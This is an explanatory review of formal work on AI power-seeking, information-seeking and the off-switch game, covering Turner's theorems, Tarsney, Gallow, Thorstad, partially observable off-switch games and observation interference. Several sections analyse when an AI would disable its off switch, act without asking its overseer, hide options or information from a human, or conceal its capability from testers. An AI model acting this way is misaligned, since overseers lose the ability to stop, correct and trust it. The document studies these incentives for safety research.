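Richens and colleagues write that a general agent "must have learned" a model of its environment, but their proof concerns only what the finished policy contains and would apply equally to one a programmer wrote by hand. The dung beetle that plugs its nest has information about its world that came from evolution. An agent that got its map this way spent none of its own resources on it, and having the map doesn't indicate that the agent would spend resources on a better one.

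The theorem also does not cover agents that have yet to learn about their environment. In the either-or goals, the first move commits the agent to one side before it has pressed the button, so it has no chance to experiment. An agent that has just arrived in an unfamiliar building could meet this standard only by luck, however good it was at learning. Richens and colleagues infer that where nobody can build an accurate map in advance, agents will have to do some of their learning while they act, no faster than they can interact with the world.

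## Whether most agents would seek information, and what else ignorance changes

An omniscient agent gains nothing by seeking information, because it already knows what it would find. We therefore cannot use a model of such an agent to predict whether real agents would seek information, yet some writers on AI risk list information among the convergent instrumental goals. Tarsney tests this claim with agents that face chance events and whose goals the modeller does not know.

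### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, and so gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a *lottery*, and compares the agent's power in different positions by the lotteries available to it in each. One position gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other does, and strictly more if it also offers some that the other doesn't.

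Free information never shrinks this set, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Suppose the walker with the umbrella, who gives rain a probability of 0.6, can get a perfect forecast for free. The table shows the lottery each plan produces.

| Plan | Dry and free | Dry but encumbered | Wet | Needs the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Always leave it | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | no |
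| Take it only if the forecast is rain | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | yes |
| Take it only if the forecast is dry | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | yes |

Without the forecast, a walker can choose either of the first two plans or a random mixture of them. The forecast makes all four plans available. Tarsney notes that this is closely related to Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility.

To work out what agents with most goals would do, Tarsney imagines an agent that draws its utilities at random from a probability distribution. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is. It must not rule out any range of utilities, and must give zero probability to valuing every outcome equally. The agent maximises expected utility and chooses at random between tied options.

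A ranking of positions is *weakly convergent* if this random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly convergent* if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely convergent* if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

Free information always passes the weak test, and it passes the strict test whenever it makes a new lottery possible. The forecast helps a walker only if the best action in rain differs from the best action in dry weather. The two differ when the walker ranks "dry but encumbered" between the other two outcomes, which happens in two of the six possible orders. If no outcomes tie, a walker with random preferences has a one-third chance of strictly preferring the forecast and a two-thirds chance of being indifferent.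 Indifferent walkers toss a coin, so the overall chance of choosing the forecast is two thirds.

Absolute convergence requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. For example, suppose someone has placed three different prizes at random behind three doors, and the agent may open one door. If it cannot look behind the doors first, it gets each prize with probability 1/3 whichever door it picks. If it can look, it can choose any prize. Every agent would look unless it valued the three prizes equally.

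### What a price does to the argument

A walker who pays a penny for the forecast can no longer end up dry, free and a penny richer. The set of lotteries with the forecast therefore no longer includes the set without it, and the theorem does not apply. If every walker dislikes losing the penny, however slightly, the indifferent walkers who used to decide by coin toss now refuse the forecast. At most a third of random walkers then buy it, compared with the two thirds who took it for free. Similarly, the agent on the simulated wheat farm almost stopped measuring an irrelevant random number once readings had a realistic price.

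Agents would accept much greater drawbacks to get information about the three doors. Suppose an agent must first risk ending up with its least favourite prize in order to look. Let its favourite prize be worth 1 and its least favourite 0. Opening a door blindly is worth at most 2/3, when the remaining prize is as good as the favourite. Looking is worth 1 minus the risk, so every agent with a preference among the prizes would accept any risk below one third.

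Tarsney's general result has the same form. If one set of lotteries extends beyond another in every direction, every random agent will accept a small enough risk of an outcome it dislikes to get the larger set. If the larger set doesn't extend beyond the other in every direction, some agents will accept such a risk and others will accept none. A modeller can therefore be most confident that agents will take risks to get information where uninformed agents have hardly any control. The prediction is weaker where a good option, such as always taking the umbrella, needs no information.

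Inclusion also leaves many pairs of options unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds nearly all outcomes good. If such an agent values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, its expected value is 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second, so it prefers the first. A "hard to please" agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 has expected values of 1/9 and 1/4, so it prefers the second.

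The two rain alarms that Blackwell's ordering could not rank are also unranked here, because each makes possible a lottery that the other does not. Tarsney's argument implies that agents will be more likely than not to accept either alarm if it is free, but it does not imply which of the two they would choose.

Tarsney expects power to predict behaviour better when an agent could come close to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Almost any agent would want that. The prediction about the doors was firm because looking behind them gives absolute power over the prize. In a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other attractive options, the theory may be of little help in predicting what an agent will do.

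### Keeping options open in a visible world

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues study a Markov decision process with finitely many states. The agent sees its state, knows the laws and follows an optimal policy, while the observer does not know its rewards. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and γ is the discount applied to each later step. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the total finite.

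Suppose an agent stands at a junction, with one room on the left and a corridor to two rooms on the right. The agent will stay forever in whichever room it enters, and it is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the left room has a power of 1/2 and the corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Going right is optimal two thirds of the time.

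The theorems do not depend on that distribution. If an assignment of rewards makes the left-hand room the best, swapping its reward with that of a room on the right makes going right optimal. Because this swap works for every such assignment, at least half of the ways of rearranging any set of rewards favour the side with more options. Turner and colleagues prove this for environments in which one set of options contains a copy of another, with some conditions on which states the agent can reach.

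A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), shows that the tendency strengthens as the number of such copies increases. In the video game Pac-Man, dying at once would be optimal under perhaps only one in a million reward functions for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. Such agents tend to avoid ending up in any single state they cannot leave, and being shut down usually puts them in one.

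An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first route is optimal for only a third of reward functions and is a detour for the rest.

### The same junction, unseen

Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold in partially observable worlds, but leave the proof to future work. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relaxes a different assumption by extending the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

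Rewriting a POMDP with beliefs as its states does not extend the proof to POMDPs. The theorems cover finitely many states, but there are infinitely many beliefs, as *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) explains. The proof also swaps the rewards of states, and swapping the rewards of two beliefs requires changing the rewards of the underlying states.

Extra options add to an agent's power only if the agent can tell them apart. In the junction example, suppose the two doors in the corridor look identical and which door leads to which room is random. An agent that goes right then enters each of the two rooms with probability 1/2, so the corridor's power falls to 1/2, the same as that of the room on the left. Which way the agent tends to go now depends on its rewards. If one of the three rooms is worth 1 and the others 0, two thirds of the possible arrangements favour going right. If two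 rooms are worth 1 and the third 0, two thirds favour going left. A sign on each door would restore the original result.

Turner and colleagues examine an agent that does not know the laws of its world. They point out that nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery just because some policy picks the winning ticket. Their example has two branches and an enormous number of actions. In the left branch, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. In the right branch, one action leads to one final state, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third.

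A fully informed agent has more power in the right branch, where it can choose from three final states. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare ones among them. That leaves it with one usable option on the right and two on the left, so it has more power on the left. Even though the world stays the same, the agent's power at the start, before it picks a branch, depends on how much it knows. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, that power is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows how to reach three of the five final states, and 5/6 for one that knows how to reach all five.

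### Having information and going after it

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, claimed that convergent goals would be useful for most final goals, and inferred from this that intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates the two claims. Being a billionaire would help many people achieve what they want, but few of them try to become one, because it would take too much time and would probably fail. The example of the walker's penny illustrates the same distinction. Gallow also warns against assuming that costs would be low for a very intelligent agent, because a cost is something the agent does not want, and what it does not want depends on its goals.

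Another of Gallow's objections applies even when information is free. Tarsney's outcomes include whether the walker gets wet but not whether it looked at the forecast, which it may also care about. Gallow therefore lets each outcome include the agent's choices. Looking and not looking then have no outcomes in common, so neither set of lotteries can include the other, and some agents will prefer not to know. Gallow proves that if the agent's utilities are independent of one another and spread symmetrically around the same average, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. It also has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given act out of three, which rules out absolute convergence.

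Looking still has an advantage in Gallow's model, because it makes more plans available. The walker has two plans if it does not look and four if it does. If its utilities for the eight combinations of weather, umbrella and looking are independent draws from a single normal distribution, it will look about 57% of the time. This is an example of a bias that Gallow finds towards choices that allow more choices later.

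When there are three or more acts, Gallow finds a second bias, towards acts that leave less to chance. If the utilities are all drawn from the same normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to √Σ*P*², where the *P*s are the probabilities of its outcomes. This factor is 1 for an act with a certain result and 0.32 for one with ten equally likely results. Acts with a wider spread are more likely to be either the best or the worst available. Gallow suggests that this bias could count against cognitive enhancement, because an agent cannot foresee what it would choose once it became more intelligent.

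Tarsney answers the point about preferences over actions by arguing that, if an observer knows nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion to seeking power for its own sake is no more likely than an attraction to it. Allowing such preferences would rule out absolute convergence, but agents might still be more likely than not to choose power. The 57% figure is consistent with this reply, though it also shows that the tendency can be slight.

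Gallow also objects that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful, in the way that birthday candles are useful if they cost nothing. Tarsney agrees that the inclusion theorem is elementary, but points out that it also implies that some agents would give something up to gain power. Applied to information, this reply works well in the example with the doors, where every agent with a preference would take a risk to look. It is less convincing for the forecast, since most random walkers would give up nothing to get it.

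### The critics' case against the theorems

Thorstad reviewed the debate as a critic of the argument that AI systems would seek power. He separates the claims that a goal is useful to an agent, that the agent is willing to pursue it, and that the agent is willing to pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught. Similarly, an agent might value a reading and still refuse to break into a database to get it.

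Much of the review concerns Turner and colleagues' method of rearranging rewards. Thorstad argues that we can learn little about what an AI system will do by counting these rearrangements, because training can shape the system's goals. Similarly, a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 did not come close to having those values reversed. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, and reply only that rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

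Thorstad's other main example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. The agent can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally has given up predicting behaviour by counting states.

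These objections are much weaker against Tarsney's argument about free information, which Thorstad's review does not discuss. The proof for inclusion does not rearrange utilities. An agent that can ignore a free observation does at least as well with it as without it, whatever its goals are, including goals that careful designers gave it, and adding irrelevant outcomes does not change this. Thorstad's demand for a link to catastrophe still applies, because an agent's willingness to accept free information does not show what it would do to other people to get information that is not free.

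Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, challenges the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would "promote" almost any goal. Philosophers explain promoting a goal in terms of either probability or fit, and Sharadin argues that neither account supports this claim. The theorems avoid this dispute by comparing expected utilities directly, but they assume that agents maximise expected utility.

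### Testing and waiting

Comparing an omniscient agent with an ignorant one that has the same goal shows how ignorance changes behaviour. Suppose each has to deliver a load, either over a bridge that will hold with probability 0.8 or by a detour. Crossing the bridge is worth 10 if it holds and −30 if it collapses, and the detour is worth 4. The omniscient agent crosses if the bridge is sound, takes the detour if it is not, and never tests anything. The ignorant agent expects 2 from crossing and 4 from the detour, so it takes the detour even though the bridge is probably sound. A perfect test would raise its expected result to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, which is 4.8 more than the detour, so it would sacrifice up to 4.8 for one.

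Ignorance therefore strengthens the prediction that an agent will test before acting, provided that the test could change the agent's choice, is worth the resources it uses, and is safer than the act. If the only way to test the bridge is to drive across it, the agent takes the detour and does not learn whether the bridge is safe.

Ignorance can make an agent more or less likely to take an irreversible step. Suppose an agent can build a dam that cannot be removed, and that will be worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Building now has an expected value of 2. If the agent will learn the dam's value next year, and a year's delay reduces that value by 1, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. The agent therefore does better to wait, whereas an omniscient agent would build at once or not at all.

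The ignorant agent waits because the dam is permanent and because it will get more information even if it doesn't build. If it could demolish a bad dam after a year for a total loss of 1, building now would be worth 5.6 and it would not wait. It would also build now if it could learn only by building, because waiting would then gain it nothing.

Turner and colleagues' theorem also suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid irreversible steps, such as breaking a vase in a room the agent has to cross. But in that result, only the observer is uncertain about the agent's goal. The agent knows exactly which options it will use, so it has no reason to preserve the others.

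The difference matters in a game that Gallow calls "Take or Wait?". Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes, and the agent's utility for each is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that knows all ten in advance takes the first only if it is the best, which happens 10% of the time. An agent that sees each prize only on its day can expect a utility of 0.85 from waiting, so it takes the first prize if its utility is above 0.85, which happens 15% of the time.

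Ignorance makes this agent less likely to wait, because it settles for a good prize when a better one may be coming. The dam was still available after the wait, but a prize the agent passes up is gone. Ignorance strengthens the case for waiting if the agent will learn more about an option it can still take later, but can weaken that case if waiting means losing the option.

### Hedging and reserves

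An omniscient agent never hedges. If it has 100 spare parts and two warehouses, and one warehouse is going to burn down, it puts all the parts in the other. An agent that thinks each warehouse is equally likely to burn may split the parts, depending on what it needs. If its job takes 40 parts, an even split guarantees success, while using one warehouse succeeds half the time. If the job takes 60, an even split guarantees failure, so the agent should put all the parts in one warehouse, which succeeds half the time. If every surviving part is worth the same, the agent has no preference between splitting the parts and keeping them together.

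Ignorance therefore makes hedging possible, but not every agent would hedge. The agent that needs 40 parts resembles Tarsney's easy-to-please agent, which most wants to avoid the worst outcomes, and the one that needs 60 resembles the hard-to-please agent. Information can also remove the need to hedge, since an agent that could easily find out which warehouse was going to burn would have no reason to split its parts.

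An agent that does not know what it will need has more reason to hold resources with many uses. Suppose a repair robot has to pack before it learns which of four jobs it will do. Each job needs its own 1-kilogram tool, and a universal tool that can do any of them weighs 3 kilograms. An omniscient robot packs the one tool it needs. An ignorant robot that must be able to do the job packs the universal tool, since all four single-job tools would weigh 4 kilograms. If it could find out the job by carrying a 1-kilogram radio, it would take the radio and one tool, for a total of 2 kilograms.

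Reserves follow the same pattern. In the Bit Universe, a sensing agent with eight hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, uses 12 units of energy on average. If it had to gather all its energy before it started, it would need 16, in case every bit was 0. An omniscient agent would gather only what it would use.

This strengthens the prediction that agents will accumulate general-purpose resources if they must gather those resources before they know what they need, or if gathering them later would be harder. It also assumes that, unlike the blind agent facing the same eight bits, these agents know how to use the resources or expect to learn.

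### Resources the agent does not know about

An omniscient agent takes every resource that is worth taking. Suppose there are twenty fields, each with a 5% chance of containing ore worth 100 after the cost of digging. The omniscient agent digs up one field on average and has no reason to touch the others. An ignorant agent that can survey a field for 3 expects to gain 5 from each survey before paying for it, so it surveys all twenty. If a survey costs 8, it surveys none, and if digging without a survey would also lose money on average, it leaves every field alone.

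Ignorance thus protects the fields only when searching them takes a lot of resources, because the agent then leaves behind ore that an omniscient agent would take. If searching takes few resources, the agent takes the same ore as the omniscient agent and also disturbs the fields that contain none. It could then do more damage than the omniscient agent if surveying means drilling or clearing the land.

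An agent that has never considered that the fields might contain ore has no reason to survey for it, however low the price. Like Turner and colleagues' agent that has not discovered the two rare actions, it treats part of its world as less useful than it is. The prediction that the agent will seize the resource fails completely, but only until it finds ore by accident, for example while digging a ditch.

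## When an AI and the human overseeing it know different things

An AI may know its surroundings well but be unsure what the people it works for want. It can learn more about what they want when they approve or stop its plans. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to examine when an AI would let a human switch it off, even though it could prevent this.

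### The off-switch game

The game has two players, an AI and a human, and one plan that the AI could carry out. The plan is worth *U* to the human, who knows this value. The AI wants whatever is best for the human but has only a probability distribution over *U*. The AI moves first and has three options. It can carry out the plan at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means telling the human about the plan and waiting for them to either allow it or switch the AI off.

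Suppose the AI thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI defers, a well-informed human allows the plan only when it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is a way of buying information, because the human's decision reveals whether *U* is positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their main result to Good's theorem about free information. They prove that an AI never does worse by deferring to a human who always decides correctly, and does strictly better if it thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. Its gain over the better of the other two options is

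Δ = min{P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0]}

The first quantity is the benefit the AI would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. In the example they are 6 and 8, so the gain is 6.

The result holds only if the human's decision depends on *U*. If lightning stopped the AI half the time, regardless of the plan's worth, waiting would have an expected value of −1, and the AI would do better to switch itself off.

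### Confident AIs and mistaken humans

The more certain the AI is about the plan, the less it learns from the human's decision. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20 while the probability that the plan is good varies. The last column applies if the human is as likely to decide wrongly about a good plan as about a bad one.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Gain from deferring | Highest error rate at which the AI still defers |
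|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

An AI that is 99% sure would also stop deferring if asking the human lowered its payoff by more than 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think deferring is sometimes wrong. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

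Adults tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows a plan worth *U* with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. If β is 5, the human allows a plan worth −5 about 27% of the time, but one worth −20 only 2% of the time. In the original example, deferring to this human is worth 5.14, not much less than the 6 it would be worth if the human made no mistakes.

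If the AI's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × P(override)

Responsiveness is how quickly the human's probability of allowing the plan rises with *U*, averaged over the AI's belief. An override is a human decision that differs from what the AI would have done on its own. The second term is the loss the AI would expect if overrides happened at random. The AI defers when its uncertainty and the human's responsiveness are large enough to make up for that loss.

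An AI that has no idea what people want cannot tell which plans to propose, so it should not be made as uncertain as possible, even though the formula might suggest this. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain strengthened its reason to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

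### Listening without obeying

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) points out that deferring is not the same as learning. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −10 to 90 to her. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and deferring to her has an expected value of 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking has the higher expected value.

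This is consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns an agent that makes an observation and then chooses freely, whereas an assistant that defers has to obey the answer. If Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, obeying them is worth 39.68, while hearing her answer and then choosing is worth 40, because the assistant would book the hotel even if she refused. For any error rate above zero, an assistant that is confident enough will prefer not to defer.

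An AI with good reason to be confident should arguably sometimes overrule a mistaken human. Neth accepts that this is rational from the AI's point of view, but it looks acceptable from outside only if the AI's prior is reasonable. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences exactly, and a suitable prior over those preferences may be just as hard to specify. Neth adds that some agents may not want the information, such as those that give extra weight to bad outcomes or doubt that they will update correctly.

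The game also assumes that the AI can learn about *U* only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide. In the original example, a perfect source would be worth 6, while deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time would be worth 4.6. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the AI's sources of information as well as its calibration.

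In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first reveals some preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto, and the AI uses them to estimate the human's utility before it decides. The human cannot always tell similar options apart. Benavoli and colleagues again find that the AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility, and that the human has no incentive to lie. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends this type of model to people who cannot rank some of their options.

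### When each side sees something different

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. But an AI with more sensors or faster computation might know things that the human does not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each player a private observation and look for the pair of policies that maximizes the players' shared expected payoff.

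In the main example, a human wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. The human knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the payoffs below, and not running it has a payoff of 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
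| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human learns nothing about the code from the request. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the human agrees. The expected payoff is 1.

Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which the human allows only on version 2.0. This raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The assistant has the same goal as a perfectly rational human, yet half the time it acts without giving the human a chance to stop it. Asking is still useful, since the best expected payoff without ever asking is 0.5.

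Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI can always defer without lowering the expected payoff. If the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer. Neither result requires the human or the AI to know the full state. The first result covers the original off-switch game because the human knows *U* and the AI has no private information.

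### More information and less deference

Under the best pair of policies, giving either player more information never lowers the expected payoff. This extends the theorem about free information to two players with a common goal. However, an arrangement with less information in total can have a higher expected payoff if it gives one player a fact that neither could work out alone in the other arrangement. Suppose there are two hidden numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or 2, and a plan is worth 2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If each player sees one number, the best they can expect is 0.75. If the human sees only whether the numbers differ, and the AI sees nothing, they can expect 1. The theorem therefore applies to two arrangements only if one results from adding noise to what the players see in the other, without passing information between them.

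A higher payoff may come with less deference. In a variant of the file example, the operating system has three equally likely versions and the code has two equally likely types.

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version, the assistant's best policy is to ask every time. The human then allows the code only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. If the human can see the full version, its best policy is to run code A without asking and ask only about code B. This gives an expected payoff of 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always asking. Seeing the second digit helps the human decide about code B but leads to worse decisions about code A. The human would refuse code A on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 1.1, where it does not.

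Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less. In another example, an assistant offers to fix bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If it can tell whether the code has few, some or many bugs, it acts alone only when there are many. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases.

Communication never lowers the expected payoff under the best policies, and an AI that can report everything it sees can always defer without reducing that payoff. In the first file example, the AI would only need to tell the human which type of code it had to raise the expected payoff to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that adding a limited channel can make an AI defer less, even if it would always have deferred without one. In some cases it then almost never defers. Suppose the AI sees one of three things but can send only two messages. If it acts alone in one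 case, it can use the messages to tell the human which of the other two it has seen. With no messages, it might have done better to defer in all three cases.

These results assume that the players share a payoff, know the structure of the game, play it once and follow the best pair of policies. They also assume that asking does not reduce the payoff, which Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 to be necessary for the main results of the original game. Human rationality matters less than one might expect, since Garber and colleagues find similar effects on deference when the human draws no conclusions from being asked. In the first file example, such a human would make the same choices.

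Garber and colleagues argue that it matters if an AI avoids being switched off, even when doing so gives the human the highest payoff, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything the human cares about. A designer might reasonably accept a payoff of 1 instead of 1.75 to keep the ability to stop the assistant.

### Warnings the human does not heed

A human can learn from a request that something is wrong only if they interpret it that way. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the human operator cannot see. The operator's expected payoff from the attempt is +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so they expect a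 payoff of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

If the operator does not treat a request as a warning, they will let the robot go ahead, so asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing what happens. The robot therefore goes ahead without asking, and the load probably falls. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, the operator would stop it. The robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that the operator is someone who would want to stop it, but asking would still raise the expected payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. Asking would be worthwhile as long as that chance was above about 12%.

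Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask. If it could also drop the plan, as in the original off-switch game, dropping it would be better than going ahead, unless an operator of the other type valued the attempt at more than 840. The example is still a useful check on the assumption that both sides follow the best pair of policies. When they don't, an AI may know about a danger, share the human's goal and still have no reason to speak up.

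The problem can lessen if the situation repeats. An operator who sees a stack topple learns that the robot's proposals are dangerous. The robot can also ask even when it expects the operator to ignore the request, so that the operator takes later requests seriously. Tong shows that this is better than never asking if the robot gives enough weight to later rounds and is confident enough that the operator would want to stop it.

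### Reasons to change what the human sees

Off-switch games are a special case of *assistance games*, in which a human and an AI share a payoff but only the human knows the preferences that determine it. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study versions where neither player sees the whole state. They ask whether an AI would ever choose an action that gives the human less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

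An AI with no private information never needs to hide information from the human. In one example, an assistant installs software that has a 50% chance of working. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it does not. Without an error log, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human does not run it. The assistant does best to switch on the log, even though it may reveal a failure, because the human can then run the experiment only when the software works. This raises the expected payoff from 0 to 0.5.

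An AI with private information may need to hide something to communicate. Suppose a user sees a list of versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the user's system. If the assistant can only remove versions from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones. Each removal hides an option, but a user who knows the assistant's policy learns which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies for the AI and the human in which the AI does not reduce the human's information, when this is judged over the AI's whole policy rather than action by action. If the AI can send messages freely, it doesn't need to remove anything.

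A second incentive comes from the AI's need to learn what the human wants. Suppose a user has to choose between two computers, both designed for ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors for the user, and it does not know which the user prefers. It can find out by making one of the two computers look like a graphics machine and seeing which one the user picks. This incentive also disappears if the user and the assistant can communicate freely, though Emmons and colleagues note that asking about every decision would be cumbersome.

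Human error provides a third incentive, even when neither side has private information. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues use the same model of error as in the off-switch game, with β equal to 1. With the summary, the user chooses between expected values of 4 and 0 and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the user often picks the worse setting when the difference is only 1, and gets 3.86 on average.

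In a simulation, the AI could hide any of five products before the human chose one. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers, one that the human could see and one that the AI might see. Hiding products lowered the payoff if the AI had no private information, and became more useful as the AI had more of it. If the human chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding all but one product, which in effect made the choice for the human.

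Emmons and colleagues call this behaviour interference and distinguish it from deception, because a human who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate probabilities. That defence is weaker in practice, because a user who sees a shortened list and does not know the policy cannot tell whether the assistant removed items to help. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could make AI systems disclose such interference and let users override it.

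### Deference without a shared goal

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch game assumes an AI that is already trying to satisfy human preferences, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Without that assumption, the human's decision may not give the AI any information relevant to its goals. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes a game in which humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Aligned and misaligned AIs may therefore both hide their capability, in which case testing does not reveal which are misaligned.

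Other models do not rely on the AI's uncertainty about preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use a limited amount of human oversight, without requiring the AI to learn what the human wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a goal in its own right. The AI's utility is a weighted sum of five scores, which reward waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects and doing its task. The task score has a fixed maximum, and the weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for failing to wait. The AI therefore waits regardless of what it and the human know, even in the cases where Garber and colleagues found that an AI would act alone.

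In the first file example, an AI of this kind would always ask. If it could not tell the human what code it had, this would lower the expected payoff from 1.75 to 1. Nayebi's version of the game allows messages, and truthfully reporting the code type would raise the payoff to 2. But an AI that always defers may still do harm, for example if the human approves a bad plan. Nayebi proves that deference and benefit are logically independent. His guarantee that the human will not be worse off on average holds only if shutting down is safe and the human stops the AI whenever they expect stopping to be better.

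## The cost of thinking, and sensors that are part of the world

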